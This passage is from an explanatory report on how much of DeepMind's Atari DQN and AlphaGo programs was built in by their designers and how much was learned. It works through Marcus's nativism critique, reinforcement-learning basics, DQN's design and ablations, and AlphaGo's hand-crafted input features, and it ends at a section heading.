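# Innate and Learned in Deep Reinforcement Learning: DeepMind's Atari, AlphaGo and AlphaStar Systems Compared

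## What is the dispute, and which systems does it concern?

Deep reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error and stores what they learn in an artificial neural network. Between 2013 and 2019 the London company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, produced programs that learned to play Atari video games, the board games Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), and the strategy video game StarCraft II. Each program's skill came partly from training and partly from components its designers had fixed beforehand, and people disagree about how much each contributed. DeepMind presented its later Go programs as having started from a blank slate. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) argued that these programs are evidence for the opposite view, because their strong play depends on what their designers built in.

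This dispute stems from a much older one about human minds. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* defines a nativist about some body of knowledge as someone who thinks it is part of a person's initial state, or develops from that state without input from the environment. An empiricist thinks the person acquires it from experience, chiefly by learning. Plato, a nativist whom Aristotle opposed, attributed innate knowledge to a previous existence. Descartes attributed it to God, and modern nativists attribute it to evolution.

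Few people now defend either extreme. Buckner (2023), in *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, follows the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis in holding that the current disagreement is about how many innate resources a mind needs and how specialised they are. These resources can be domain-specific, like a prey detector that responds only to flies and does nothing but dart the tongue, or domain-general, like a memory that can store any experience. Nativists expect a mind to need many domain-specific resources, while empiricists expect it to manage with a few domain-general ones.

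Marcus cites a count of more than two dozen senses of "innate" in biology and settles on "acquired independently of learning". The word is easier to define for a machine, because people wrote the program. Here, innate, or built in, means whatever the designers fixed before training began and the program did not acquire from data or play. This includes more than developers usually mention. Marcus lists the number of layers in a neural network, the number of units in each, what the inputs and outputs represent, the learning rule and the speed of learning. What a program picks up from records of human games is learned, but it is also *prior knowledge*, a wider term for any information about a task that a learner has before its own experience of it, whether designers wrote it in or it came from other data.

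### How a program learns to play

In reinforcement learning the learner is an *agent*. At each step it receives an *observation*, such as a screen image or a board position, and chooses an *action*, such as a joystick direction or a point on which to place a stone. It then receives a *reward*, a number that the designers have tied to success: points scored, perhaps, or +1 for a won game and −1 for a lost one. Training should raise the total reward over time. Usually the designers count later rewards for a little less, so that the total is

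r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The rule by which the agent chooses its actions is its *policy*. Many agents also have a *value function*, an estimate of how much reward will follow from a given situation. In a board game this amounts to an estimate of the chance of winning.

The difficulty is that rewards come late. A chess program learns that it has lost only after a long series of moves, and, as Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, points out, the result carries no indication of which moves were to blame. One remedy is temporal difference learning, which turns the problem into one of prediction. The program estimates the value of a situation, moves on, estimates again, and corrects the earlier estimate towards the later one:

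new V(s) = V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here V(s) is the value of the earlier situation, V(s′) is the value of the later one, r is any reward received in between, and α is a small number that sets the size of the correction. If a program rates a position at 0.50 and the next at 0.70, with no reward in between, γ at 1 and α at 0.1, the first rating rises to 0.52. Over very many games, these corrections carry the effect of final wins and losses back to the moves that led to them. Designers can also skip the intermediate estimates and correct every position's value towards the final result of the game.

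No program could keep a separate entry for every position in Go or every possible Atari screen, so these systems use a *neural network* to make the estimates. The network has layers of simple units, joined by connections of adjustable strength, or *weights*. The weights start at random values. After each batch of examples, an algorithm measures the error of the network's outputs and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, a procedure called gradient descent. Rothschild writes that today's networks begin with virtually no information about their tasks, which makes the empiricist reading of them attractive.

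The arrangement of the connections, however, is set by the designers rather than by training. A Go board has 361 points, so a layer that joined every point to every unit of an equally large next layer would need 361 × 361 = 130,321 weights. It would also have to learn a pattern in one corner separately from the same pattern in the centre. A *convolutional* layer instead applies one small detector, say three points by three with nine weights, at every place on the board. (Real networks use many such detectors side by side.) Because the designers have made every place share the same weights, a pattern that the network learns in one place is available everywhere.

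Two more techniques matter for board games. In *self-play*, the program trains on games it has played against itself or its earlier versions. This provides unlimited experience without human records, but it requires a working copy of the game. In *Monte Carlo tree search*, the program chooses a move by simulating many continuations from the current position, spending most of its effort on the promising ones, and picking the move that comes out best. In the programs that Marcus discussed, programmers wrote the search procedure by hand.

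### Marcus's formula

To compare what different systems start with, Marcus wrote cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

The letter *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate representational formats, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In a Go program, the rule that adjusts the weights belongs to *a*, and the encoding of the position as a 19 by 19 grid belongs to *r*. Rotating the board does not change the value of a Go position, and this fact belongs to *k* if the designers use it in training. The games the program plays against itself are *e*. In Marcus's account, a true blank slate would have *k* and *r* at zero and *a* at a very small value, and would learn everything else from experience. He attributes roughly this view to John Locke, who compared the mind at birth to white paper.

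Marcus's formula is a way of sorting components. It cannot be used for calculation, because he leaves *f* unspecified and the letters have no units. Some components are also hard to classify. He counts tree search partly under *a*, for the procedure, and partly under *r*, for the trees. He puts the rules of Go under *r*, although many readers would call them knowledge.

Buckner's more fundamental objection is that Locke denied innate ideas but not innate faculties, and freely assumed innate powers of memory and reflection. An "empiricist" as the formula defines one is therefore closer to the most extreme behaviourists of the twentieth century than to Locke, and Laurence and Margolis complained that so strict a reading leaves hardly any empiricists to argue with. *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence* (Long, 2024) instead classifies a system by the kind of features it starts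 with. A system is nativist if any of them are domain-specific and empiricist if all are domain-general. By that test, convolution, which works on photographs as well as Go boards, makes a system much less nativist than the rules of Go do. Marcus's letters can accommodate this distinction, since he allows each innate ingredient to be general or specific, but the distinction is lost when one system is simply said to have "more" than another.

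### Why no learner starts from zero

The value of *a* cannot be zero, because nothing learns without a mechanism for learning, and that mechanism must exist before the learning it makes possible. The linguist Norbert Hornstein (2018) made this point in *What's innate?*, a reply to Marcus, with whom he otherwise largely agreed. He thought Marcus had conceded too much by asking *how much* is innate. When theories are compared by quantity, the one with less machinery looks simpler, which gives the empiricist an advantage from the start. Hornstein preferred to ask what kind of structure is innate.

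Marcus appealed to a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem. Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, under the usual way of counting errors, any two learning algorithms perform equally well on unseen cases when averaged over all possible problems. For yes-or-no questions, according to *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), every learner's average accuracy is 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin.

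A toy case from Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, makes the result easy to check by hand. Each morning somebody gets a bowl of oatmeal, which is either tasty (T) or not (N), and has to predict which from the mornings before. Take two learners. Both guess T on the first day. After that the repeater expects whatever happened yesterday, and the alternator expects the reverse. After two tasty mornings they hold exactly the same data, yet the repeater predicts a third tasty bowl and the alternator a bad one. Over three days there are eight possible histories:

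| History | Repeater's errors | Alternator's errors |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each learner makes 12 errors in 24 guesses. It gets every guess right in one history, every guess wrong in another, and some right and some wrong in the other six. The same holds for all 128 learners possible in this small world. They differ in their *inductive bias*, the tendency to favour some generalisations over others given the same data, and a learner cannot get its first such bias from the data. A Go program also depends on an inductive bias whenever it values a board it has not encountered before.

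The No Free Lunch theorem supports less than people sometimes claim. It averages over all histories with equal weight, which amounts to assuming that the past carries no information about the future. Under that assumption, no way of learning is better than another. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject the assumption as unmotivated but keep a weaker conclusion, that any algorithm that works from data alone fails in some situation where a different one would succeed. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), ties success to how well an algorithm is aligned with the real world. The bias need not be specific to a domain. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* cites work showing that a general preference for simple patterns is enough for learning wherever the data are simple. So every learner has some bias, but the theorem does not imply that a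 Go program must have the rules of Go.

For the claim that *r* cannot be zero Marcus turned to Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*. Imagine training the same learner many times, each time on a fresh sample of games, and asking it on each occasion for the value of one particular position. Leaving random noise aside, its average squared error has two parts:

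expected squared error = bias² + variance

In statistics, bias is the distance between a learner's average answer and the truth, and variance is the scatter of its answers from one sample to the next. A learner that looked only at the number of stones on the board would have high bias, because its answers would be steady but mostly wrong. A learner that kept a separate record for every position, and assumed nothing about which positions resemble each other, would be right on average. But it would have high variance, because each answer would depend on the few games that reached that position, and only a huge number of games would reduce that variance. Geman and colleagues concluded that the fundamental challenges for neural networks concern "representation rather than learning per se".

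Strictly, this argument is about how much data is needed. More data reduces the variance, and self-play can produce a great deal of data. A simpler reason why *r* is never exactly zero is that observations have to reach the program in some format, even if it is only a grid of pixels.

### The debate of October 2017 and Marcus's paper

On 5 October 2017 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a debate between Marcus and Yann LeCun titled *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?* LeCun, who worked at New York University and Facebook's AI laboratory, was the best-known champion of convolutional networks. The centre's announcement described him as a defender of general mechanisms for learning from the environment, and Marcus as a critic who thought such systems would stay limited without much more innate, domain-specific machinery. Marcus listed ten candidates for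 innate machinery, including representations of objects and of causality. The moderator, the philosopher David Chalmers, pressed LeCun on the list. By Marcus's account, LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate and proposed no others. Marcus took this to mean that LeCun wanted *a*, *r* and *k* all to approach zero.

Four months later, LeCun's view was less absolute. According to See (2018), who moderated a discussion at Stanford on 2 February 2018 between LeCun and the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning, both men called structure necessary. Manning considered it a necessary good, but LeCun called it a "necessary evil" because any assumption that designers impose will be wrong for some of the data. LeCun also claimed that a network without such constraints would work just as well but take longer to train. He guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete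 in ten years, though See observes that they are his own most famous contribution and an innate prior. Marcus quoted a 1989 paper in which LeCun had written that good generalisation depends on building in some knowledge of the task. LeCun and Marcus therefore differ less over whether present systems have innate structure than over whether to add more, as Marcus would, or to remove it as learning improves, as LeCun would.

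DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that trained without human games, in *Nature* later in October, within weeks of the New York debate. AlphaZero, which extended the method to chess and shogi, followed in December. Marcus discussed both programs in lectures at that winter's main machine-learning conference, where he spoke briefly with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis, and published his paper in January 2018. He did not question the programs' strength, and he welcomed their mixture of neural networks and hand-written search as close to what he had been recommending. But he objected to DeepMind's use of the term "tabula rasa", and added that the company's older Atari system had come nearer to a blank slate than its Go programs.

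Marcus thought it indisputable that DeepMind had removed less human knowledge than it claimed. He admitted that the case for building in more was weaker, since nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many different problems. Rothschild, writing eight years later with far more successful systems to look at, still leaves the underlying question open. He argues that one learning method now works for images, language and games, but that the systems using it may still have domain-specific biases.

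### Two meanings of "AlphaStar"

In his January 2018 paper, Marcus used "AlphaStar" as a collective name for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. In a footnote he also wrote "Alpha*", which suggests that the star was a wildcard. A year later DeepMind gave the name AlphaStar to a different program, its agent for StarCraft II, so nothing Marcus wrote about "AlphaStar" in that paper concerns StarCraft. In this report, "AlphaStar" means the StarCraft II agent, and "the AlphaGo family" means the three board-game programs.

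In order of appearance, the systems are:

- **December 2013:** the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned Atari games from the screen and the score.
- **February 2015:** an improved DQN, which DeepMind tested on 49 Atari games.
- **January 2016:** AlphaGo, which learned Go from records of human games and then from self-play.
- **October 2017:** AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from self-play alone.
- **December 2017:** AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi with one method, training afresh for each game.
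- **January 2019:** AlphaStar, the StarCraft II agent; a fuller version followed in *Nature* that October.

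## What was built into the Atari deep Q-network?

The deep Q-network, or DQN, is the oldest of these systems and the one that Marcus thought came closest to a blank slate. It learned to play games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) reported results for a first version on seven games. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues), published in *Nature* in February 2015, reported results for a larger version on 49. Mnih and colleagues wrote in the *Nature* paper that the system learned "with only very minimal prior knowledge". Checking that description requires examining the whole system, including the software that connected the network to the games.

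Most of that software came from outside the project. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues had released a program, described in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), that runs Atari games on an ordinary computer and turns each one into a reinforcement-learning problem. It outputs the screen image, 160 pixels wide and 210 high, 60 times a second. It accepts 18 joystick actions, made up of nine stick positions, each with or without the button pressed. It also supplies a reward and a signal that the game has ended. Programmers write the code for both separately for each game, and the reward is usually the change in the score since the previous frame.

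### From the screen to a joystick move

Before a screen image reached DQN's network, the designers' code simplified it. The console could draw only a few moving objects at once, so some games showed certain objects on even frames and others on odd frames. The code merged each frame with the one before it, keeping the higher value at every pixel, so that no object disappeared. It then discarded the colour and shrank the picture to 84 by 84 pixels. One still image cannot show which way a ball is moving, so the code stacked the four most recent images into a single input of 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

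In the 2015 version, this input passes through three convolutional layers, with 32, 64 and 64 small pattern detectors, and then through a layer of 512 units, each connected to every unit in the previous layer. The last layer has one output for each joystick action. These sizes imply about 1.7 million weights, with fewer than 80,000 in the convolutional layers.

Each output is an *action value*, Q(s, a), which estimates the total discounted reward if the agent takes action *a* in situation *s* and plays as well as possible afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value, holds it for four frames and then chooses again, so it makes 15 decisions a second. Mnih and colleagues give an example from a trained network playing Pong. While the ball was some way off, every action had a value of about 0.7. A little later, when the paddle had to move up to meet the ball, the value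 of "up" stayed high and the value of "down" dropped to −0.9, because moving down would have lost the point.

### How the network learns

DQN learns these values by *Q-learning*, an older method that applies the temporal difference idea to actions. After each move the program has four pieces of information: the situation *s*, the action *a*, the reward *r* and the next situation *s′*. From these it computes a target,

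y = r + γ × (highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

and then gradient descent adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error,

loss = [ y − Q(s, a) ]²

Suppose the agent shoots an enemy ship worth 200 points. During training, the designers' code replaces every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, which is called *reward clipping*, so *r* is 1. The discount γ is 0.99. If the best action value in the next situation is 4, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.96. If the network's current estimate for the shot is 4.5, the error is 0.46, and the adjustment moves the estimate a little closer to 4.96.

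If the ship is worth 10 points instead, clipping still turns the reward into 1, and the target is still 4.96. The network therefore cannot learn that one ship is worth twenty times as much as the other. With unclipped rewards, the two targets would have been 203.96 and 13.96. Mnih and colleagues accepted this loss of information because scores differ greatly between games, and clipping let them use the same learning rate for all of them. They measured the agent's performance by the real score.

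When an episode ends, no future reward remains, so the target is *r* alone. In games with several lives, the designers ended the training episode whenever the agent lost a life. If the agent in the example lost a life without scoring, the target would be 0 instead of 3.96. The network therefore learned to give low values to fatal moves, even in games where losing a life costs no points.

Neural networks had often become unstable when combined with Q-learning, and several parts of DQN are designed to prevent this. A *replay memory* holds the last million experiences, and each update to the network uses 32 of them drawn at random. Consecutive screens are nearly identical, so training on them in order would teach the network the same thing over and over. They also depend on the current policy, so an agent that favours moving left collects mostly experience from the left of the screen. Sampling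 at random from a long memory reduces both problems.

The 2015 version added a *target network*, an older copy of the network that the program uses to compute the targets and refreshes only at intervals. Without it, an adjustment that raises the estimated value of one situation tends to raise the value of the next one too. That raises the target, so the estimates can keep rising. The designers also limited the error in each update to between −1 and 1.

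The exploration rule is the crudest built-in part. The agent starts by choosing every action at random. Over the first million frames, the share of random actions falls steadily to 10 per cent, where it stays for the rest of training.

### What the designers supplied

The table sorts what DQN had before training by how widely each item would apply.

| Supplied in advance | Specific to |
|---|---|
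| Functions that read the score and detect the end of the game | One game |
| The number of valid joystick actions (4 to 18), without their effects | One game |
| The number of lives left, with a lost life ending the training episode | One game |
| Merging of neighbouring frames to remove flicker | Atari |
| Greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels, in stacks of four | Atari |
| Each action held for four frames | Atari |
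| Rewards clipped to −1, 0 or 1 | Atari |
| Learning speed, memory size, discount and other settings | Atari |
| Convolutional layers | Neither (any images) |
| Q-learning, discounting as such, replay memory, target network, random exploration | Neither |

The middle rows are debatable. Holding an action for several steps applies to many tasks, but the designers chose the number four from experience with Atari. In the 2013 version, the right number also depended on the game. The lasers in Space Invaders blinked in time with the sampling, so they became invisible when the system used every fourth frame. Mnih and colleagues used every third frame for that game, the only setting they varied between games. In 2015 they merged neighbouring frames, which fixed the problem for the whole console and let them use four for every game.

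The 2015 paper lists only four pieces of prior knowledge: that the input consists of images, the score, the number of actions, and the life count. It describes the score as having "no modification", although DeepMind clipped it in training. The list omits the frame stack, the repeated actions and the discount, presumably because DeepMind counted these as part of the method. They belong on the list under Marcus's definition of innateness, which covers anything present before learning.

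Of these entries, the life count fits least well with DeepMind's statement that DQN had only the inputs a human player would have. People can see their remaining lives on the screen, but DQN's training code got the number directly from the emulator. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, advised researchers to stop using it because it is game-specific and does not always help. Using life information can change scores a lot. *Beyond the Rainbow* (2024), a study of a later DQN descendant, tested a related practice in which the agent gets a signal at each lost life but plays on, and concludes that scores obtained this way are not comparable with scores obtained without it.

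Mnih and colleagues chose the settings by an informal search on five games (Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider) and kept them fixed for the other 44. This makes the settings less of a problem, because the other games tested whether they suited Atari games in general. They did train a separate network for each game, so DQN could not use what it learned in Pong to play Breakout. Its only prior knowledge in each game was what people had built in.

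The designers supplied no rules for any game. The network started with no representation of a ball, a wall or an enemy, and no information about what any joystick action did. Earlier Atari learning systems had more built in. Some subtracted the background from the picture and gave each colour a separate channel. Mnih and colleagues pointed out that this comes close to labelling the objects, since many games draw each type of object in its own colour.

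The emulator does contain the rules, in the form of the game's program, but DQN could use it only as a player would, by acting and observing the result. DQN's designers did not use the Arcade Learning Environment's ability to save a game at any moment and restore it later, which lets a program try out many continuations before choosing a move. Bellemare and colleagues used this feature for a form of Monte Carlo tree search that averaged 290,700 points at Asterix, compared with 987 for their best learning program. In Seaquest the averages were 5,132 and 665. The search took about 15 seconds per action and learned nothing, but its scores show how much an exact simulator can improve play.

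### How well DQN played

The 2013 version trained for 10 million frames on each game. The table compares its average scores with those of a random player and of an expert human after about two hours with each game. The last column applies the formula that DeepMind adopted in 2015:

100 × (DQN − random) / (human − random)

| Game | Random | DQN, 2013 | Human | DQN as % of human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
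| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 560 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 | 232 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 128 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 53 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 11 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 6 |

DQN did best in games where quick, accurate reactions are enough. Mnih and colleagues attributed its low scores on other games to the need for long-term strategy. The results were still striking for 2013. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls that games researchers had widely regarded neural networks as too slow and inaccurate to be useful.

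For the 2015 paper, DeepMind trained the larger network on each of the 49 games for 50 million frames, or about 38 days of play. The 50 million includes only the frames on which the agent made a choice, one in four. Machado and colleagues give the full count as 200 million, which matches the 38 days at 60 frames a second. A professional games tester, who had practised each game for about two hours, provided the human scores. DQN beat the best earlier learning methods on 43 games. On 29 games it reached more than 75 per cent of the tester's score, which was DeepMind's own definition of human level.

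In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, DQN learned a strategy that nobody had programmed. It dug a tunnel at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it to destroy bricks from behind.

Such scores could be misleading because the emulator was deterministic. The same actions from the same start always led to the same result, so a program could do well by memorising a sequence of moves without using the screen. Machado and colleagues wrote such a program, called the Brute. They then introduced *sticky actions*, which give the emulator a 25 per cent chance at each step of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. With sticky actions, the Brute's average score at Asterix fell from 6,909 to 308, while DQN's fell from 3,501 to 3,123. In Space Invaders, DQN's average hardly changed, from 673 to 687. On the five games they tested, DQN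 had therefore learned to respond to the screen.

Mnih and colleagues also measured what individual parts contributed by retraining DQN without the replay memory, without the target network, and with a single linear layer in place of the convolutional network. Each change lowered the scores, and according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, removing the replay memory caused "a severe deterioration". These parts, all from the bottom rows of the inventory, contain no facts about Atari. DQN needed built-in machinery to succeed, as nativists would expect, but it was the general kind that empiricists allow.

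Machado and colleagues report that a linear method using features hand-designed for Atari matched DQN on several games. In their view, the neural network replaces the need for good features with a need for a good architecture and algorithm. Some of the designers' effort moved from describing the games to building the learner.

Of the 49 games, DQN did worst at Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player explores rooms full of traps. Points are rare in the game, and DQN's exploration depends on finding some by chance. If the first reward required just ten particular actions in a row, a player choosing at random among 18 actions would get them right about once in 3.6 trillion attempts. DQN also discounts future rewards by a factor of 0.99 per decision. At 15 decisions a second, a reward one minute away is 900 decisions away, so it counts for only about 0.0001 of its value (0.99⁹⁰⁰). Mnih and colleagues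 named Montezuma's Revenge as an example of the games that every agent of the time played poorly because they require longer planning.

### Replacing the Atari heuristics with learned components

In *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether DQN's Atari-specific parts were necessary or merely convenient by removing them from an agent. The agent was an *actor-critic*, which learns a policy and a value function side by side, so the results are evidence about DQN's heuristics more than about DQN itself. Hessel and colleagues mention Marcus's paper as part of the wider debate their work belongs to.

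They built an agent with a learned substitute for each heuristic:

- For the fixed action repeat, the agent chose how long to hold each action, up to six steps.
- For the fixed discount, gradient descent adjusted γ during training, according to its effect on the undiscounted score.
- For reward clipping, a method called PopArt tracked the average and the spread of the returns and let the network work in those units. If returns average 500 with a spread of 200, a return of 900 becomes 2. Large and small rewards keep their proportions.
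- For the greyscale, shrunken and stacked images, the network received single colour frames at full resolution and had a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next and so can learn what to remember.

None of the agents used the life count. The team then replaced one learned component at a time with the old heuristic, or removed it without a replacement. They ran every version eight times on each of 57 games and compared the median human-normalised scores.

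The network did not need the standard image processing and did better when it learned from full colour frames. The learned discount also did slightly better than the hand-tuned one, and it varied widely between games. The agent's effective horizon grew to nearly 1,000 steps or more in Robotank and Bank Heist but shrank in Double Dunk. An agent with no discount did very badly overall. Learned action repeats did nearly as well as a fixed repeat of four. An agent that chose an action on every frame kept up for the first 100 million frames and then stopped improving, possibly because it explored less well.

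Reward clipping was the exception. It clearly outperformed PopArt, although both did far better than learning from raw scores. Hessel and colleagues suggest that clipping does more than bring rewards to a common scale. An agent with clipped rewards tries to score often, whatever the points are worth, and in many Atari games an agent that scores often usually gets a high total. Clipping may also make learning easier by changing how the agent explores and how much risk it takes. They did not test these explanations separately. In a few games, including Centipede, the clipped agent got stuck in a poor strategy and PopArt scored much higher, as one would expect where the size of a reward matters.

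The team then tested two agents, without retuning them, on 28 tasks in which a program controls simulated physical bodies. One agent had all the learned components and the other had all the Atari heuristics. The agent with learned components did much better on average. In aggregate, it also beat the published results of an agent that other researchers had tuned for these tasks. The heuristics contained assumptions about Atari that did not hold elsewhere, though they had looked like neutral engineering when researchers worked only on Atari.

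The experiment provides good evidence against domain-specific parts but little against innate structure as such. People designed PopArt and the recurrent layer, and they set the limit of six repeats and the speed at which the discount could change. The team replaced specific built-in parts with general ones. Even the convolutional layers did not suit the control tasks, which supply lists of measurements instead of pictures, so the team had to remove convolution from both agents before the transfer.

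### Atari learning in 2025 and 2026

Much of what was built into DQN is still in use. The agent in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control* (2026) plays Atari from four stacked greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels, holds each action for four frames and is trained on clipped rewards. *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same convolutional layer sizes as the 2015 DQN, a replay memory of a million experiences and batches of 32. The life signal and reward clipping have been kept less often. For instance, in *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026), an episode ends only when the agent has lost all its lives, and the code rescales rewards instead of clipping them.

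Later agents score far higher than DQN, and the computing needed to reach those scores has become modest. Clark, Evers and Hare (2025), in *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow*, added a recurrent memory to a descendant of DQN and raised its typical human-normalised score by 35.6 per cent across the Atari benchmark. Their agent trains for the usual 200 million frames within a day on one high-end desktop computer, and its results come close to those of the best agents, which need much more time. The agent does not learn entirely from scratch, because its memory takes input from a network that had already learned to classify photographs and stays fixed during training. Giving the memory shrunken images instead also improved on the agent without a memory, but the photograph network helped more. In the terms used here, that network is prior knowledge learned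 from other data, and the 2015 DQN had no such network.

The games that DQN failed at remain difficult. Many researchers have tried to solve them by rewarding an agent for finding something new, but according to *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), most such methods score no points in Montezuma's Revenge. The strongest recent progress is in Lintunen and Machado's *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026). Their agent, Wayfarer, holds the record on a set of ten especially difficult games among agents that learn from a single stream of play rather than from many copies of a game running in parallel. Its largest gains are in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, and it uses the same settings for every game.

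Wayfarer learns skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room or going down a ladder, without its designers specifying them. One network looks for features of the screen that change slowly as the agent plays. These features tend to differ when two places are hard to travel between, such as two rooms joined by one door. A second network learns to increase or decrease each feature, which in practice teaches it to move between such places. A third learns from the score when to use these skills and when to use single joystick actions. A slow feature could also be something no action affects, such as a clock. The agent therefore also learns to infer its own actions from the changes they cause, which directs it towards the parts of the screen it can control.

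Wayfarer does not clip rewards either. It compresses large values with a formula based on the square root, so 200 becomes roughly 13.2 and 10 becomes roughly 2.3. The 200-point and 10-point ships from the earlier example would no longer give the same reward signal. Wayfarer has considerably more built in than DQN had, but Lintunen and Machado's additions are general. They are assumptions that the world has regions, that moving between them is useful, and that an agent controls only part of what it observes.

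Pitfall!, a jungle game with very few rewards and many similar-looking scenes, has been harder still. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (2026), which tests a new exploration method on the game, describes it as largely unsolved under sticky actions by agents without human demonstrations or domain knowledge.

Other researchers now test how much an agent can learn from little play. A common benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 400,000 frames of each of 26 games, which is about two hours of play and one five-hundredth of the standard amount. Results are uneven. In *NASDAQ* (2026), the agent of the same name averages 75 points at Boxing and 1,183 at Alien, compared with human reference scores of 12.1 and 7,127.7 listed in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). Given enough play, agents trained on a single game are still hard to beat. In *AtariBench* (2026),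 such agents came first on 14 of 16 games against general-purpose models that process both images and text.

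## What was built into AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero?

DQN could learn what a joystick action did only by taking it. DeepMind's board-game programs were given the rules of their game, so they could work through thousands of continuations before choosing a move. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it.

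No program can examine every possible sequence of moves in Go or chess. A typical Go position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which gives roughly 250¹⁵⁰, or 10³⁶⁰, possible sequences. The same estimate for chess gives about 10¹²³. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways to reduce the work. A program can stop partway through a sequence and estimate who is winning, and it can consider only moves that look promising. AlphaGo used neural networks for both and combined them with a hand-written search.

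### AlphaGo and its human games

DeepMind first trained a *policy network* to predict which move a strong human player would make. The training data contained 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on the KGS Go Server, a site for online play. The network predicted the human move 57 per cent of the time, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier system.

The network received each position as 48 *planes*, which are 19 by 19 grids of numbers. Three planes marked the player's stones, the opponent's stones and the empty points, and eight showed how recently each stone was played. Most of the others contained the results of calculations that DeepMind's programmers had written. They gave the number of empty points next to each group (its *liberties*), the number of stones a move would capture, and the number of liberties the player would have after it. Two planes showed whether a move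 would succeed in a *ladder*, a series of repeated threats to capture a group that can drive it across the board. Another marked the legal moves that did not fill the player's own *eyes*, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive.

Silver and colleagues measured what these features contributed. A network with only 12 planes, which covered the stones and the recent moves, predicted 54.7 per cent of human moves, while a network of the same size with all 48 planes predicted 55.4 per cent. The extra planes mattered more in play than in prediction. When each network guided AlphaGo's search, the one with 12 planes won only 34 per cent of the games between them.

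DeepMind then made a copy of the policy network and improved it by self-play against earlier versions of itself. After a day, the copy won more than 80 per cent of its games against the original. A separate *value network* learned to predict the winner from a position. When DeepMind trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. The team therefore generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. The value network thus learned from self-play between players that had started out by imitating people.

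AlphaGo also used *rollouts*, in which a much simpler policy played a position out to the end of the game to see who won. This policy chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the policy network, and matched the human move 24.2 per cent of the time. It also learned from human games, using small patterns of stones and a few handcrafted features that encoded common-sense Go knowledge. AlphaGo's estimate for a position was the average of the value network's output and the result of a rollout. If the network gave +0.2 and the rollout ended in a loss, which counted as −1, the estimate was −0.4.

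Each of these parts contributed to AlphaGo's strength. On a single machine, the full program had an Elo rating of 2,890. (A lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of games.) The rating fell to 2,177 without rollouts, to 2,416 without the value network, and to 2,077 when a simpler pattern-based policy replaced the policy network. The policy network alone, without search, reached 1,517.

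AlphaGo's search worked better with the original policy network, which imitated human players, than with the stronger one produced by self-play. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. Human games therefore influenced which moves AlphaGo considered in every match it played.

AlphaGo was not limited to moves a person would make. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to nil. In March 2016 an improved version beat Lee Sedol, then one of the best players in the world, four games to one. In *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, Dean (2026) recalls that the 37th move of the second game against Lee astonished the commentators. DeepMind's engineers put the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, also writes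 that AlphaGo consisted of "fairly standard pieces", most of which her students already know.

### How the search chooses a move

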